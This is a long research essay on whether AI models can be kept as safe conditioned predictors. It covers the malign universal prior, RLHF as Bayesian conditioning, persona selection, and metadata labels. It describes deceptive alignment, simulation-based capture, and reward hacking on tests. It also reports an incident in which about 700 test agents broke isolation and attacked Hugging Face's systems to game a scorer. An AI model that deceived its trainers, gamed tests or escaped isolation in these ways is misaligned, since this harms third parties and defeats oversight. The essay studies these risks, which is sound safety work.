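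Their program still has to compete with the honest one, which simulates our universe and reads the real camera. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program 10 bits shorter has 1,024 times the weight. The honest program needs many bits to pick out one camera in the universe, whereas the beings can work out for themselves which data matter. Xu guesses that they would care about between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and about one decision in a thousand. They could therefore concentrate their influence by a factor of a billion to a trillion, which is equivalent to 30 to 40 bits.

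### Replies to the argument

*Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* objects that the beings can't know where their output is. In a Turing machine, the simple model of a computer that these arguments use, the program writes its results on a separate tape that has no effect on the simulated world. The beings would therefore have no evidence of where their output is, so they would have to guess, and their intelligence wouldn't help.

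Christiano replied in the comments that the honest program has the same problem. Very few rules for reading data from a universe pick out one camera on Earth. The beings could make their message much easier to find by writing it in star-sized clumps of matter or in the most energetic events in their universe, and they could use many such places at once.

Christiano's critic asked whether a program could search directly for data that feed into important predictions, which would select important data as the beings do but without needing them. Christiano thought it extremely likely that a program searching for deliberate messages would be shorter than this one. The critic's first guess was that their lengths were within 8 to 15 bits of each other, which could still mean a factor of 256 to about 33,000 in weight. Both were estimating by intuition, and the conclusion depends on differences this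 small.

A reviewer of Xu's essay raised a different objection. Given enough data, Solomonoff induction predicts as well as the best program for any computable world, so beings who keep making false predictions eventually lose all their influence. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that the choice of programming language also makes little difference in the long run, because changing it changes the number of errors only by a constant.

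These guarantees limit how many errors there are, but not when they happen. Beings who predicted correctly for decades could make a single false prediction about whether a new AI was safe, and the predictor would lower their weight too late to prevent the harm. The reviewer also pointed out that the guarantees fail when the world reacts to the predictor's output, as traders do to a share forecast, or when it contains a second such predictor. The reviewer concluded that the danger depends on the predictor's surroundings as well as on its prior.

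Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take Christiano's argument more seriously because Solomonoff induction does not predict that it is running on a computer. Anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of that universe, so this looks like a mistake that someone could exploit. Wyeth still had many reservations. A commenter on the post guessed that the argument would fail if formalised, and noted that it might not apply to a real machine, which could only approximate Solomonoff induction.

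An approximation of the universal prior has limited computing power, and any beings it simulates have less. In the discussion under *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), one participant argued that understanding the prior well enough to control it would have to take these beings less computing power than using the prior takes. Another replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem vary enormously in efficiency.

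The worry may not depend on Solomonoff induction. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, contends that it follows from a more general argument. If so, showing that no machine can run Solomonoff induction would not be enough to dismiss it. A predictor might reach the same conclusion by estimating how many simulations of its situation other agents would run.

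### Why a better condition doesn't help

Users can't condition a predictor on its data coming from the real world, because they can only condition on observations, and a simulation can contain any observation. For example, a simulated newspaper could report that nobody runs simulations.

Unlikely conditions make the problem worse, for the same reason as with a malign AI that already exists. If the model initially gives a one-in-a-million chance to a simulation whose operators would produce whatever the user conditions on, then conditioning on something with a one-in-a-million chance of happening in the real world raises the probability of a simulation to about one half. Users could lower the risk from an existing AI by conditioning on an earlier period, when such an AI was less likely to exist. But a simulation can be set in any period, so Hubinger and colleagues see no similar way to lower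 this risk.

The problem also affects conditioning on a random number generator producing the signal for people to ignore a forecast, because a simulation's operator might arrange such a convenient result.

Hubinger and colleagues consider two ways a model might avoid capture without help from the user. It might never represent the simulation hypothesis, since doing so doesn't improve its score in training. But a model that had learned to search very generally for explanations of its data would come across the hypothesis anyway. The model might instead consider the hypothesis but refuse to be influenced by it, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail. Hubinger and colleagues think this would probably require training something more like an agent, which they want to avoid. They conclude that we would probably need tools for inspecting what a model is computing to be confident about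 this.

### When the predicted people notice

The people in a prediction can also suspect that they are in a simulation, even if their world is consistent. For example, a predicted Bill Gates whose answers are used to run a real company might then refuse to answer, or give advice that serves himself instead of the company.

It is harmless for predicted people to believe they live in a simulation, since some real people believe this and a good predictor should reflect that. Problems arise when the predicted people have evidence that their real counterparts would lack and try to influence whoever is reading. The user then receives a message directed at them instead of a prediction of ordinary research or business advice.

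Improbable conditions provide such evidence. Suppose a user asks a model to predict a long research project during which a random number generator gives a result with a 1% chance on ten separate occasions. The probability of all ten results is 1 in 10^20. The predicted researchers can calculate this too, so they would have good reason to think that somebody had arranged their world.

The model could avoid this by predicting people who never notice anything odd, since it determines what they think as well as what they see. However, real researchers would notice an impossible run of luck, so the prediction might become less accurate. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using conditions that are plausible in the real world. This is easier with a written prompt than with fine-tuning by human feedback, where nobody writes the condition down and developers could accidentally create a suspicious one.

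### How far the argument applies to neural networks

Anthropic capture would require a trained neural network to consider where its data come from, including the possibility that they come from a simulation. The network would also need to reason about the people or AIs running the simulation well enough to guess what they want, and to change its output based on that guess. Predicting the next word of a web page requires very little of this.

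One reviewer of Xu's essay thinks the argument would still apply to any sufficiently powerful AI whose hypotheses are about its own observations, including neural networks. An ordinary theory of the world has to explain the world and then specify which observer in it the AI is. A simulation built around the AI would explain why the AI has its viewpoint, so a preference for simple explanations favours the simulation. This reasoning doesn't apply to a predictor with a fixed physical camera, because there is no question of which observer it is.

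Another participant in that discussion, who had defended the original argument, doubted that it would matter much in realistic cases, because a predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its computing power badly. It could have used that intelligence directly. The reviewer answered that the predictor only has to reason about the simulators, which takes far less computation than running them. People, for example, reason about superintelligent AI without being able to build it.

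Whether a predictor is benign may also depend on the network's design. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* reports Christiano's view that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. In such a network, every step of the calculation has its own adjustable numbers, so a long calculation needs a long description, and a short program that simulates a universe loses its advantage. Christiano's view doesn't cover today's language models, which share weights by applying the same numbers at every position in a text, but this doesn't mean they are malign.

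The experiments described earlier bear on the question only indirectly, because they don't show whether a model considers simulated sources. Even when a prompt gave another year, models often used tenses that fit the end of their training data, which looks more like a fixed camera than a flexible search over possible sources. But recent models are good at working out whether a person or an AI wrote a text, so they can infer at least some facts about where data come from.

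Hubinger and colleagues propose an experiment that would come closer. Researchers would give a model less and less likely conditions and watch how its predictions change. The conditions might start with a fall in the production of AI chips, then move to all AIs spontaneously melting, and then to the present being ancient Greece. If the model began to predict interventions from outside the world as the conditions became stranger, that would be some evidence that it was using the reasoning behind anthropic capture. If it wrote fiction instead, it might only be treating the prompt as a story.

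We have little reason to expect capture in current models on ordinary prompts. The risk is more serious when people ask a much more capable predictor about very unlikely worlds, as they would in the most ambitious versions of conditioning.

Hudson says this threat is not unique to predictive models, and an agent that believed it was in a simulation might well act to please whoever ran it. But an agent may have a defence that a predictor lacks. A commenter on Xu's essay suggested that an agent could judge its options by their effects on what it values instead of by what it expects to observe. Such an agent could act as if it were in the real world even if it thought it was probably in a simulation, because its choices would matter far more in the real world. A pure predictor has to output the most accurate probabilities for its next observation, so if it thinks a simulation is likely, its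 predictions have to reflect that.

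## A chat assistant: conditioned predictor or agent

The remedies described so far work by changing what a predictor expects to observe, so they would not work on an agent that only behaves like a predictor. The paperclip agent, for example, would respect a condition only while doing so led to more paperclips. A chat assistant could be such an agent, since pre-training might have produced one or fine-tuning might have turned a predictor into one.

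### Why pre-training might produce a predictor

Researchers use the term inner alignment for getting a model to adopt the goal its developers intended, and not some other goal that leads to the same behaviour in training. Hubinger and colleagues compare three kinds of model that would all score well at prediction:

- a model that has the goal of prediction written directly into its weights, the numbers that training adjusts;
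- a model that stores only a pointer to that goal and looks up the details in its knowledge of the world;
- a deceptively aligned model, which has some other goal.

A deceptively aligned model doesn't have to store the goal it is being trained on, because it can work out what earns a good score when it needs to. If training favours models with short descriptions, this gives deceptive models an advantage, which grows with the complexity of the intended goal.

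Suppose each extra bit of description halves a model's chance of emerging from training, as it halves a program's weight in Solomonoff induction. If the goal of making paperclips takes 50 bits to describe and satisfying human preferences takes 200, a deceptive paperclip model is 2^150 times as likely as an honest model with the human goal. If predicting the next observation takes 52 bits, the deceptive model is only four times as likely as the predictor. The figures are invented and real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the example shows why Hubinger and colleagues care so much about the simplicity of prediction.

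The order in which a model learns things may also matter. A model might first learn rough goals that work well enough. If it comes to understand its training before those goals become accurate, it can keep them and pretend to have the intended ones. This is a serious risk for goals that take a long time to learn, but a model could learn a goal as simple as prediction before it understood enough to pretend.

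Pre-training also scores each prediction separately, so it doesn't push a model to stop being myopic. Deception requires goals about the future, since waiting would otherwise serve no purpose. It also requires the model to have the information that it is a model in training. That information helps very little with predicting ordinary web pages, although it would eventually help with some, such as research papers about language models. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect predictors to lack this information for longer than other systems, but not forever.

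### The cost of a camera and the reuse of planning

The goal "predict the next observation" is incomplete because it doesn't define what counts as an observation. The model has to extend the process that produced its data to cases that never arose in training, such as a world with several possible data streams or one where nobody is left to collect data. An honest model also needs extra information to rule out simulated sources and avoid anthropic capture.

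A deceptive model doesn't need that information, since it can adopt whichever interpretation of its data gives it the most power. But it needs its own "camera", because an AI that wants paperclips must be able to count them in any situation. Hubinger and colleagues think the outcome depends mainly on which camera is simpler, and suggest collecting training data by as simple a procedure as possible. In the example above, ten more bits for the honest model's camera would raise the deceptive model's advantage from a factor of four to about 4,000. Nobody can measure these lengths in a neural network, so the argument supports the claim that prediction is a safer goal to train than human preferences, but can't establish that training for prediction is safe.

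Another problem is that a model that predicts people well must be able to plan, because people plan. A pre-trained model uses this ability only to work out what a planner would write next. Further training could lead the model to use it for goals of its own, which would take a much smaller change than learning to plan from scratch.

To predict tomorrow's posts on the Alignment Forum, even a pure predictor has to choose what to think about, because it can't work out everything about the world. A very capable one might search for a program that solves part of the problem, find one with harmful aims and run it. An agent with good goals would want to avoid this, but a pure predictor has no preference either way. The predictor might also treat the rest of the world as a resource for its calculations. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having such models reason mostly in written steps, so that no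 single step is powerful enough to contain a dangerous search. They also suggest using the model to check its own searches once it is able to.

Predicting hypothetical worlds also makes deception harder to catch, because nobody can compare the answers with real outcomes. People could check whether a predicted world develops plausibly, or mix in questions with known answers, but a deceptive model might detect those questions, or answer falsely on the chance that nobody checks. Hubinger and colleagues would rather prevent such a model from arising than rely on catching it.

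In a later online discussion, Hubinger wrote that when the paper came out he had been fairly convinced that deception was unlikely in a model that had only been through pre-training. He put the chance at about 1%, including models with light further training. A critic replied that the paper didn't read as if its authors thought the risk was so low, and quoted a 30% estimate Hubinger had given about two years earlier. Hubinger explained that the 30% also covered models that had gone through more than pre-training. The critic's own estimate was perhaps 5%, for a purely pre-trained model able to replace all human experts. Hubinger then agreed that 1% was too low and changed his estimate to 5%, which he had also given in a talk. In another comment he gave 5 to 10%.

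They ended up with similar numbers but for different reasons. The critic thought the simplicity argument was mostly unimportant, and asked why "the data was scraped in exactly this way" should be a simpler goal than "the answers were rated in exactly this way". The critic found the lack of self-knowledge and long-term aims more convincing. Both depend on the kind of training, so they are much less reassuring about a chat assistant that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to complete long tasks.

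### What a reward does to a predictor

A prompt can condition a model on particular words, but not directly on a property such as "this text never involves violence". Developers can instead train the model by rewarding text that has the property. The RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that a model trained this way is still a predictor, and that the reward has only changed the condition under which it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

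The main theoretical support for the conditioned-predictor view comes from *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022). The paper first considers training that only maximises reward. The best model then always produces the text with the highest reward, or one of several if they tie, and no longer represents a range of things people might write.

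Developers commonly prevent this by penalising the model for moving away from the base model. Write π₀(x) for the probability that the base model gives to a text x, π(x) for the probability under the fine-tuned model, and r(x) for the reward. Training then maximises

average reward − β × D(π, π₀)

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the fine-tuned model's own texts. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model is

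π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Agentic Monte Carlo*, a paper on training agents, gives a recent proof (*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026)), which takes only a few lines. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × D(π, π*)

Training can't change the first term. The second is at its best, zero, only when the fine-tuned model equals π*.

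The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, in which the base model supplies the prior and exp(r(x)/β) takes the place of the likelihood. For example, suppose a question has two possible answers, and the base model gives the first a probability of 10% and the second 90%. If the first has a reward of 1, the second has a reward of 0, and β = 0.5, the odds of the first are multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 45%. The table shows why training should stop there.

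| Probability of the rewarded answer | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (base model) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 45% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.15 | −0.15 |

With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000, and the probability reaches 99.96%. With no penalty, it would be 100%, as if the evidence were conclusive.

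Some rewards match a condition exactly. One example is the logarithm of a person's estimate of the probability that a text has some property. With β = 1, the formula then multiplies the base model's probability for the text by that estimate, as Bayes' rule requires. Hubinger and colleagues recommend rewards of this kind, or at least rewards with an upper limit. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.5, no text can become more than 7.4 times as likely as in the base model, so a manipulative text with a one-in-a-million probability stays very rare. With β at 0.1, the same text could reach a probability of about 2%.

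### How far real training follows the formula

The formula describes the best model for the objective, which training may not reach. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why average reward in earlier experiments grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Developers also often drop the explicit penalty and instead stop training before the model has moved too far from the base model. Hubinger and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which, at a given distance from the base model, the penalty raised the score used in training but not the quality that score was meant to measure. They infer that the choice between a penalty and early stopping may matter little in practice, although the mathematical result doesn't cover early stopping.

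Contrary to the formula, fine-tuned models also often settle on one kind of answer that earns a high reward and stop producing others that would do equally well. A model trained to avoid harm may refuse harmless requests, for example. Hubinger and colleagues' explanation is that pre-training penalizes a model for giving a low probability to something people wrote, so it learns to allow for everything they might write, while fine-tuning penalizes it only for producing something people dislike, so it can keep to a few safe answers. They add that this narrowness might help, since a model that sometimes writes things no human would write predicts humans poorly.

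A more basic limitation is that almost any change to a model fits the formula. As long as the original and changed models both give every text some probability, some reward turns one into the other, so a deceptive agent could satisfy the equation as well as a predictor could. The result concerns only the texts a model produces in the situations it was trained on, while the conditioning hypothesis also covers new situations, where a predictor and an agent could behave very differently.

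Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which reinforcement learning could turn a predictor into an agent. First, training for helpfulness might begin by making the model predict a very helpful agent in full, including its background and setting. Since the reward requires only the helpful behaviour, training could then remove everything except the part that pursues goals, and let that part choose the outputs directly. Second, a fine-tuned model has to store the condition in its weights, whereas a prompt would supply it directly. If the condition is complicated, an agent with a simple goal that works out what earns reward may have a shorter description than a predictor with that condition. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning, or penalising departures from the base model, should help against the first problem, because the model must still be able to predict everything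 else.

### One reward fits many conditions

Even if fine-tuning always produced a conditioned predictor, developers wouldn't know which condition they had set. A reward for helpful answers fits the condition "this is a very helpful AI", but Hubinger and colleagues point out that it fits "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well. A reward for beautiful pictures might make a model predict a more beautiful world, or a photographer who wants to please the person giving the ratings.

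The problem resembles the diamond and the screen. If a helpful AI and a pretender would give the same answers in training, those answers don't change the relative odds the base model assigned them. Training could also raise the pretender's odds. Suppose the base model considers a helpful AI 99 times as likely as a pretender, but the pretender, which cares only about ratings, gets the top rating for 88% of its answers and the helpful AI for 80%. Each top-rated answer then multiplies the pretender's odds by 1.1. After 50 in a row, the odds have risen by a factor of 117, and the pretender is the more likely author, with a probability of 54%. More training of the same kind would make the pretender even more likely. Developers would have to include situations in which the two behave differently, but a skilled pretender would try to behave well in any situation that looked like a test.

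### Evidence that fine-tuning selects a character

If fine-tuning works like conditioning, teaching a model one narrow habit should also shift its other behavior to fit the kind of author who has that habit. Betley and colleagues found such an effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that they fine-tuned several models on answers containing code with security flaws, and the models then gave toxic answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the conversation presented the flawed code as educational.

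The educational version is the most informative part of the experiment, because its code was just as flawed. A person who slips security flaws into someone's program is probably careless or malicious, but a person who writes them for a lesson is not. A predictor that infers the author from the answers should therefore change only in the first case.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) bases a general account of chat assistants on this explanation. In this account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and further training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. The paper also describes an experiment from *Weird Generalization* (Betley and colleagues) in which a model learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was last true in 1889. Both the names and the count fit a nineteenth-century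 author, though the names alone don't imply a number of states.

In another experiment they report, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training had included no examples of it doing so. Reward alone can't explain this, since nobody had rewarded a German answer. The model had learned a fact about a character and then predicted what that character would write.

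Studies of models' internal activity support the same view. According to Marks and colleagues, researchers found a pattern in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. Strengthening the pattern makes the model behave worse, and weakening it has the opposite effect. The pattern is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters, so the fine-tuning seems to have drawn on a character type the model already knew. Another group found that an internal direction separating the Assistant from other characters also exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals.

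Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measured how far a learned habit spreads. They trained two small open models on four habits, including mentioning goblins and flattering the user, under 15 system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation), producing 120 fine-tuned models. Habits learned under a prompt that left the model close to its default assistant character tended to appear under other prompts too, while habits learned under a more unusual character tended to stay confined to it. The correlation between a character's distance from the default and how confined the habit stayed was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

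Zhao and colleagues then moved a "playful" character close to the default before teaching the model to cheat on programming tests. Without that step, cheating was 18.5 percentage points more common under the playful prompt than under others, but with it the difference disappeared. This is what we would expect if the model treated its training as evidence about an author, since odd behaviour under odd instructions is weak evidence of how someone normally behaves. But we would expect the same from almost any neural network, because learning usually carries over more between similar inputs. The experiment therefore fits the idea of a shared character but doesn't show that the model is predicting one.

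Other results suggest that any such inference is only approximate. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared how often fine-tuned models showed a trait inside and outside the area they had trained on. After a standard statistical transformation, the two rates fell roughly on a straight line shared by models of different families and sizes. Training longer or faster mostly moved a model along the line. But training only the later layers made unsafe behaviour spread less, even when the model learned it thoroughly in the original area. A Bayesian update depends only on the prior and the evidence, so the choice of layers shouldn't matter.

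### Where the assistant is more than a predictor

Marks and colleagues also report evidence against the strict version of the hypothesis. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the user would ask for help with a simple probability problem, one of the tasks the model most prefers. If it landed tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it rather than reply to it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

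The result of a coin flip doesn't depend on which task the Assistant prefers, so a predictor should give heads and tails about the same probability. In 50 variants of the test, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, the base model typically did so, while the fine-tuned model gave a higher probability to the result that led to the preferred task. Fine-tuning had therefore changed predictions about events outside the Assistant's control.

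Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The whole network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes. The model may also have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. Under the last explanation, the model is still a predictor, but the world it predicts is strangely biased. Whatever its cause, the bias makes the model's forecasts less reliable, because a predictor biased toward pleasant outcomes will understate the chance of disasters.

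In other tests the fine-tuned model looked much like a base model. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file. They take this as evidence against a hidden agent that pursues its own aims everywhere, though an agent that wanted to stay hidden would presumably write the same thing.

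Goals could also enter through the choice of character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to answer as Bob whenever the Olympics come up and as Alice otherwise. The system would then deceive its users even though neither character lies. Studying the characters one at a time would not reveal this.

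Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, are unsure how complete their account is. They expect that much more reinforcement learning could make it less accurate, because networks that start from random weights can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, with no human character to draw on. They had seen no sign of such a change during 2025, when companies greatly expanded this kind of training.

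Even where their account is right, it does little to support Hubinger and colleagues' proposal. One of the first things a model learns in fine-tuning is that the Assistant is an AI, so developers have conditioned the model to predict an AI, which the proposal tries to avoid. In one test, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, but it is common in stories about dangerous AI.

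### Agents that pursue the score

Reinforcement learning on long tasks often leads to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a programming model might write code that passes the visible tests but doesn't work. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model that had learned such tricks under one system prompt kept using them under prompts that explicitly forbade it. A predictor should respond to such a clear instruction, unless its training had already led it to predict an author who ignores instructions.

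The most serious case so far occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, examined the agents' records (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score anyway. Their written reasoning showed that they realised the attack was unethical and outside their task.

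An agent that values its score would behave this way. The agents kept the same aim for days, tried one method after another and accepted serious harm to others. But the records don't fit a simple score-maximiser perfectly. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the group, and Wijk and colleagues found a general inclination to help their "peers". Several of the agents that took such risks had little left to lose, so the sacrifice may have been smaller than it seems. Still, loyalty to a group is a familiar trait of human characters, and it didn't obviously raise the agents' own scores.

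A defender of the conditioning hypothesis could therefore say that training had selected a character who will do anything to pass a test, and that the models predicted that character accurately. We can't tell from the incident whether this is right, because nobody ran the same tasks with a base model or with a different condition. The distinction makes no difference to the victims, but it matters for choosing a remedy, because a new condition could replace a bad character but might only teach an agent with its own goal to hide that goal.

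Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy that suits the first possibility. During reinforcement learning, they added a KL penalty that kept the model close to a chosen reference character. Reward hacking fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its accuracy gains. This gives some support to the view that a penalty can preserve most of what a model was before training. Nobody has shown that it would work for agents trained as heavily as OpenAI's.

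### Whether a useful model must know what it is

The sceptic who listed objections under Hudson's post argued that conditioning can outperform ordinary RLHF as a safety method only if models generalise almost exactly as the theory describes. The coin flips support this objection. An approximate theory can explain why training on insecure code leads to toxic answers, but a user who asks for years of research from an improbable world needs the theory to hold almost exactly, because even a small departure from prediction by the model could decide whether its advice is honest.

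Hudson, whose case rests on more capable models, replied that RLHF will also become riskier with them because deceptive alignment becomes a realistic possibility. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about the conditioning hypothesis. If it is false, nobody has a good reason to expect RLHF not to produce deceptive models, so the problem affects every method that uses RLHF. If it is true, developers who hope to train something other than a predictor may get a conditioned predictor anyway. Both replies show that the alternatives are dangerous too, but neither shows that conditioning works.

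The sceptic did accept a more modest use of the idea, which is to adjust training on the assumption that models generalise somewhat like conditioned predictors. Developers already have one such technique, inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompts so that the user openly asks for the bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on insecure code in this way do not become broadly misaligned, because writing flawed code on request is no longer evidence of malice.

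The sceptic also objected that useful models must understand, at least to some extent, that they are AIs. A model working through a long problem has to divide it into steps that suit its own abilities, which differ from a person's. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a serious difficulty. Users could condition on people whose strengths resemble the model's, but then the "people" are more likely to be AIs. Users could also have the predicted people plan the work for an AI, but that puts AIs into the predicted world.

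For other uses, Hubinger and colleagues answer that the predicted person can have the knowledge. A user can describe the model's situation in the prompt and ask what a human who understood it would do. The model need not apply the description to itself. An assistant that has to speak as an AI could first predict a human's answer and then predict how a human would reword it as an AI's. These arrangements are strange enough that the model might still infer an AI author. Also, if the system turned out to be an agent and not a predictor, training it to present itself as human would be training it to lie.

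The sceptic's remaining worry was that a model which detects that it is an AI might perform only as well as GPT-3.5. Some of the AI-written text in a model's training data comes from old, weak systems, so an accurate prediction of "an AI's answer" could be mediocre. Today's assistants say they are AIs and do far better than GPT-3.5, so this drop is not inevitable. However, developers fine-tune those assistants heavily for good answers, which would correct any drop in quality. A user who avoids such training to keep the model a predictor loses that correction. The worry therefore applies most to the purest form of the proposal, in which a base model has to infer from the prompt alone how capable the author of the text it is predicting is.

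## Setting the condition through the training data

Developers can label each training document with a quality score, a date or a source, and users can later put the label they want at the top of a prompt. The base model then doesn't have to infer who is writing from the rest of the prompt alone. Developers can also leave documents out so that the desired condition holds throughout the training data. Both methods act during pre-training, which Hubinger and colleagues consider relatively unlikely to produce deceptive agents. They also let people choose the condition and write it down, which a reward in fine-tuning does not.

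### Quality labels

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of labels on models with 124 million parameters, which was tiny even then. For one of the three tasks, a classifier estimated how likely each sentence in 1.95 million documents was to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful. A program put a "good" marker in front of sentences with low enough scores and a "bad" marker in front of the rest, and the model learned to predict the markers together with the text. When the researchers prompted the finished model with a "good" marker, its samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without labels.

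Deleting the bad documents also reduced unwanted text. But on the other two tasks, personal information and code style, deletion reduced general ability more than any other method tested, at least by the paper's main measure. A model trained on labelled text can still learn from the bad documents. Labelling from the start also worked better than correcting the model later. The score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 with labels throughout, and 0.0018 when a model trained normally on half the data and got feedback only on the other half.

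Write c for the label and x for a text. A model that has learned the labels perfectly gives the text a probability of

P(x | c) = P(c | x) × P(x) / P(c)

Since P(c | x) can't exceed 1, conditioning on a label c can make a text x at most 1/P(c) times as likely as before. If half of all text is labeled "good", conditioning on that label can at most double a text's probability. If only one text in a million has the label, conditioning on it can make a text up to a million times as likely, whether a brilliant person or a malign AI wrote it. Rare labels are therefore dangerous in the same way as improbable prompts.

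The label also reflects only the classifier's output, so a polite lie is labeled "good". For alignment research, a "good" label could mean only that a reader or program rated the text highly.

A label also doesn't guarantee what the model will write when the rest of the prompt suggests different text. Korbak and colleagues used another language model to search for prompts that brought out bad behaviour. The labelled models resisted these prompts much better than ordinary models did, but their scores kept getting worse over ten rounds of searching, with no sign of levelling off.

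### Sources and dates

Hubinger and colleagues suggest marking every training document with its web address and date. A user could then ask for a post from the Alignment Forum itself, and the model would be less likely to predict a parody on some other site. Because the marks would be inserted at random points in the text, the user could also open a new mark after the model has written a page and see which source and date it fills in. This would give some evidence of what the model was predicting.

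The marks would have to be accurate throughout training, and Hubinger and colleagues want developers to commit publicly to keeping them accurate. Otherwise, the model could treat a surprising date as a labelling error. Users could still put false marks in their prompts, as long as the model has learned to predict only its training data. But a model that predicts any stream of text resembling its training data might come to predict false marks in prompts as well.

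Larger experiments have since tested source labels. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. A model trained without domain names averaged 55.7% with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

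The labels also worked as conditions. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no domain name in the prompt, 60.9% with a trivia site's domain name, and 53.6% with the domain name of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's domain name made the model's writing less toxic. Even domain names that the researchers invented to suit each test raised its average score by half a point, but they made almost no difference to the ordinary model's score.

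The result with invented names is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a date that never occurred in training, because the model had to generalise from names it had seen. But responding to the word "quiz" in a name is much easier than inferring what a research community would have discovered by 2050. The faster learning also doesn't show that the model understood its sources, because it did just as well on the tests when Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a meaningless string. The benefit seems to come from marking which documents come from the same source.

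They also left the domain names out of the training loss, because including them slightly hurt the results. A model trained this way isn't taught to predict a source, so it is poorly suited to the backwards check. Developers may have to accept slightly worse performance to make that check work.

Labels might even weaken the ability that conditioning relies on. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports experiments with text from artificial grammars, in which labels improved some results and worsened others. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring a document's hidden properties from a short stretch of text. This may be because the label normally supplies the answer, so the model has less need to learn the inference. A model would need this skill to deduce an unusual world from a few newspaper reports.

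Gao and colleagues' largest model had 8 billion parameters, and they did not study whether the labels' effect changes after fine-tuning. It is also unknown whether a date label would shift a much larger model's predictions into the future. The copies of OLMo 2 that learned a shifted year but mostly kept their old tenses show that a model can learn a date without applying it.

### Stating a reward

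A label can also be a number. A decision transformer learns from records of past attempts at a task, each marked with the reward it earned. The reward comes before the actions in each record, so a user can state a reward and have the model predict the actions that would earn it. Korbak and colleagues point out that their "good" marker works in much the same way.

Hubinger and colleagues like this approach mainly because the user can choose the exact level of reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning pushes a model towards higher scores in general. If the best essays a model can write earn 7 out of 10 from expert readers, a user can ask a decision transformer for a 7. Asking for a higher score would make a superhuman author more likely without improving the essay.

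They compare this to a quantilizer, a system that chooses at random from the best few per cent of ordinary options instead of searching for the single best. If it draws from the best 1%, no option can become more than 100 times as likely, so a harmful option that had a one-in-a-million chance then has at most a one-in-10,000 chance.

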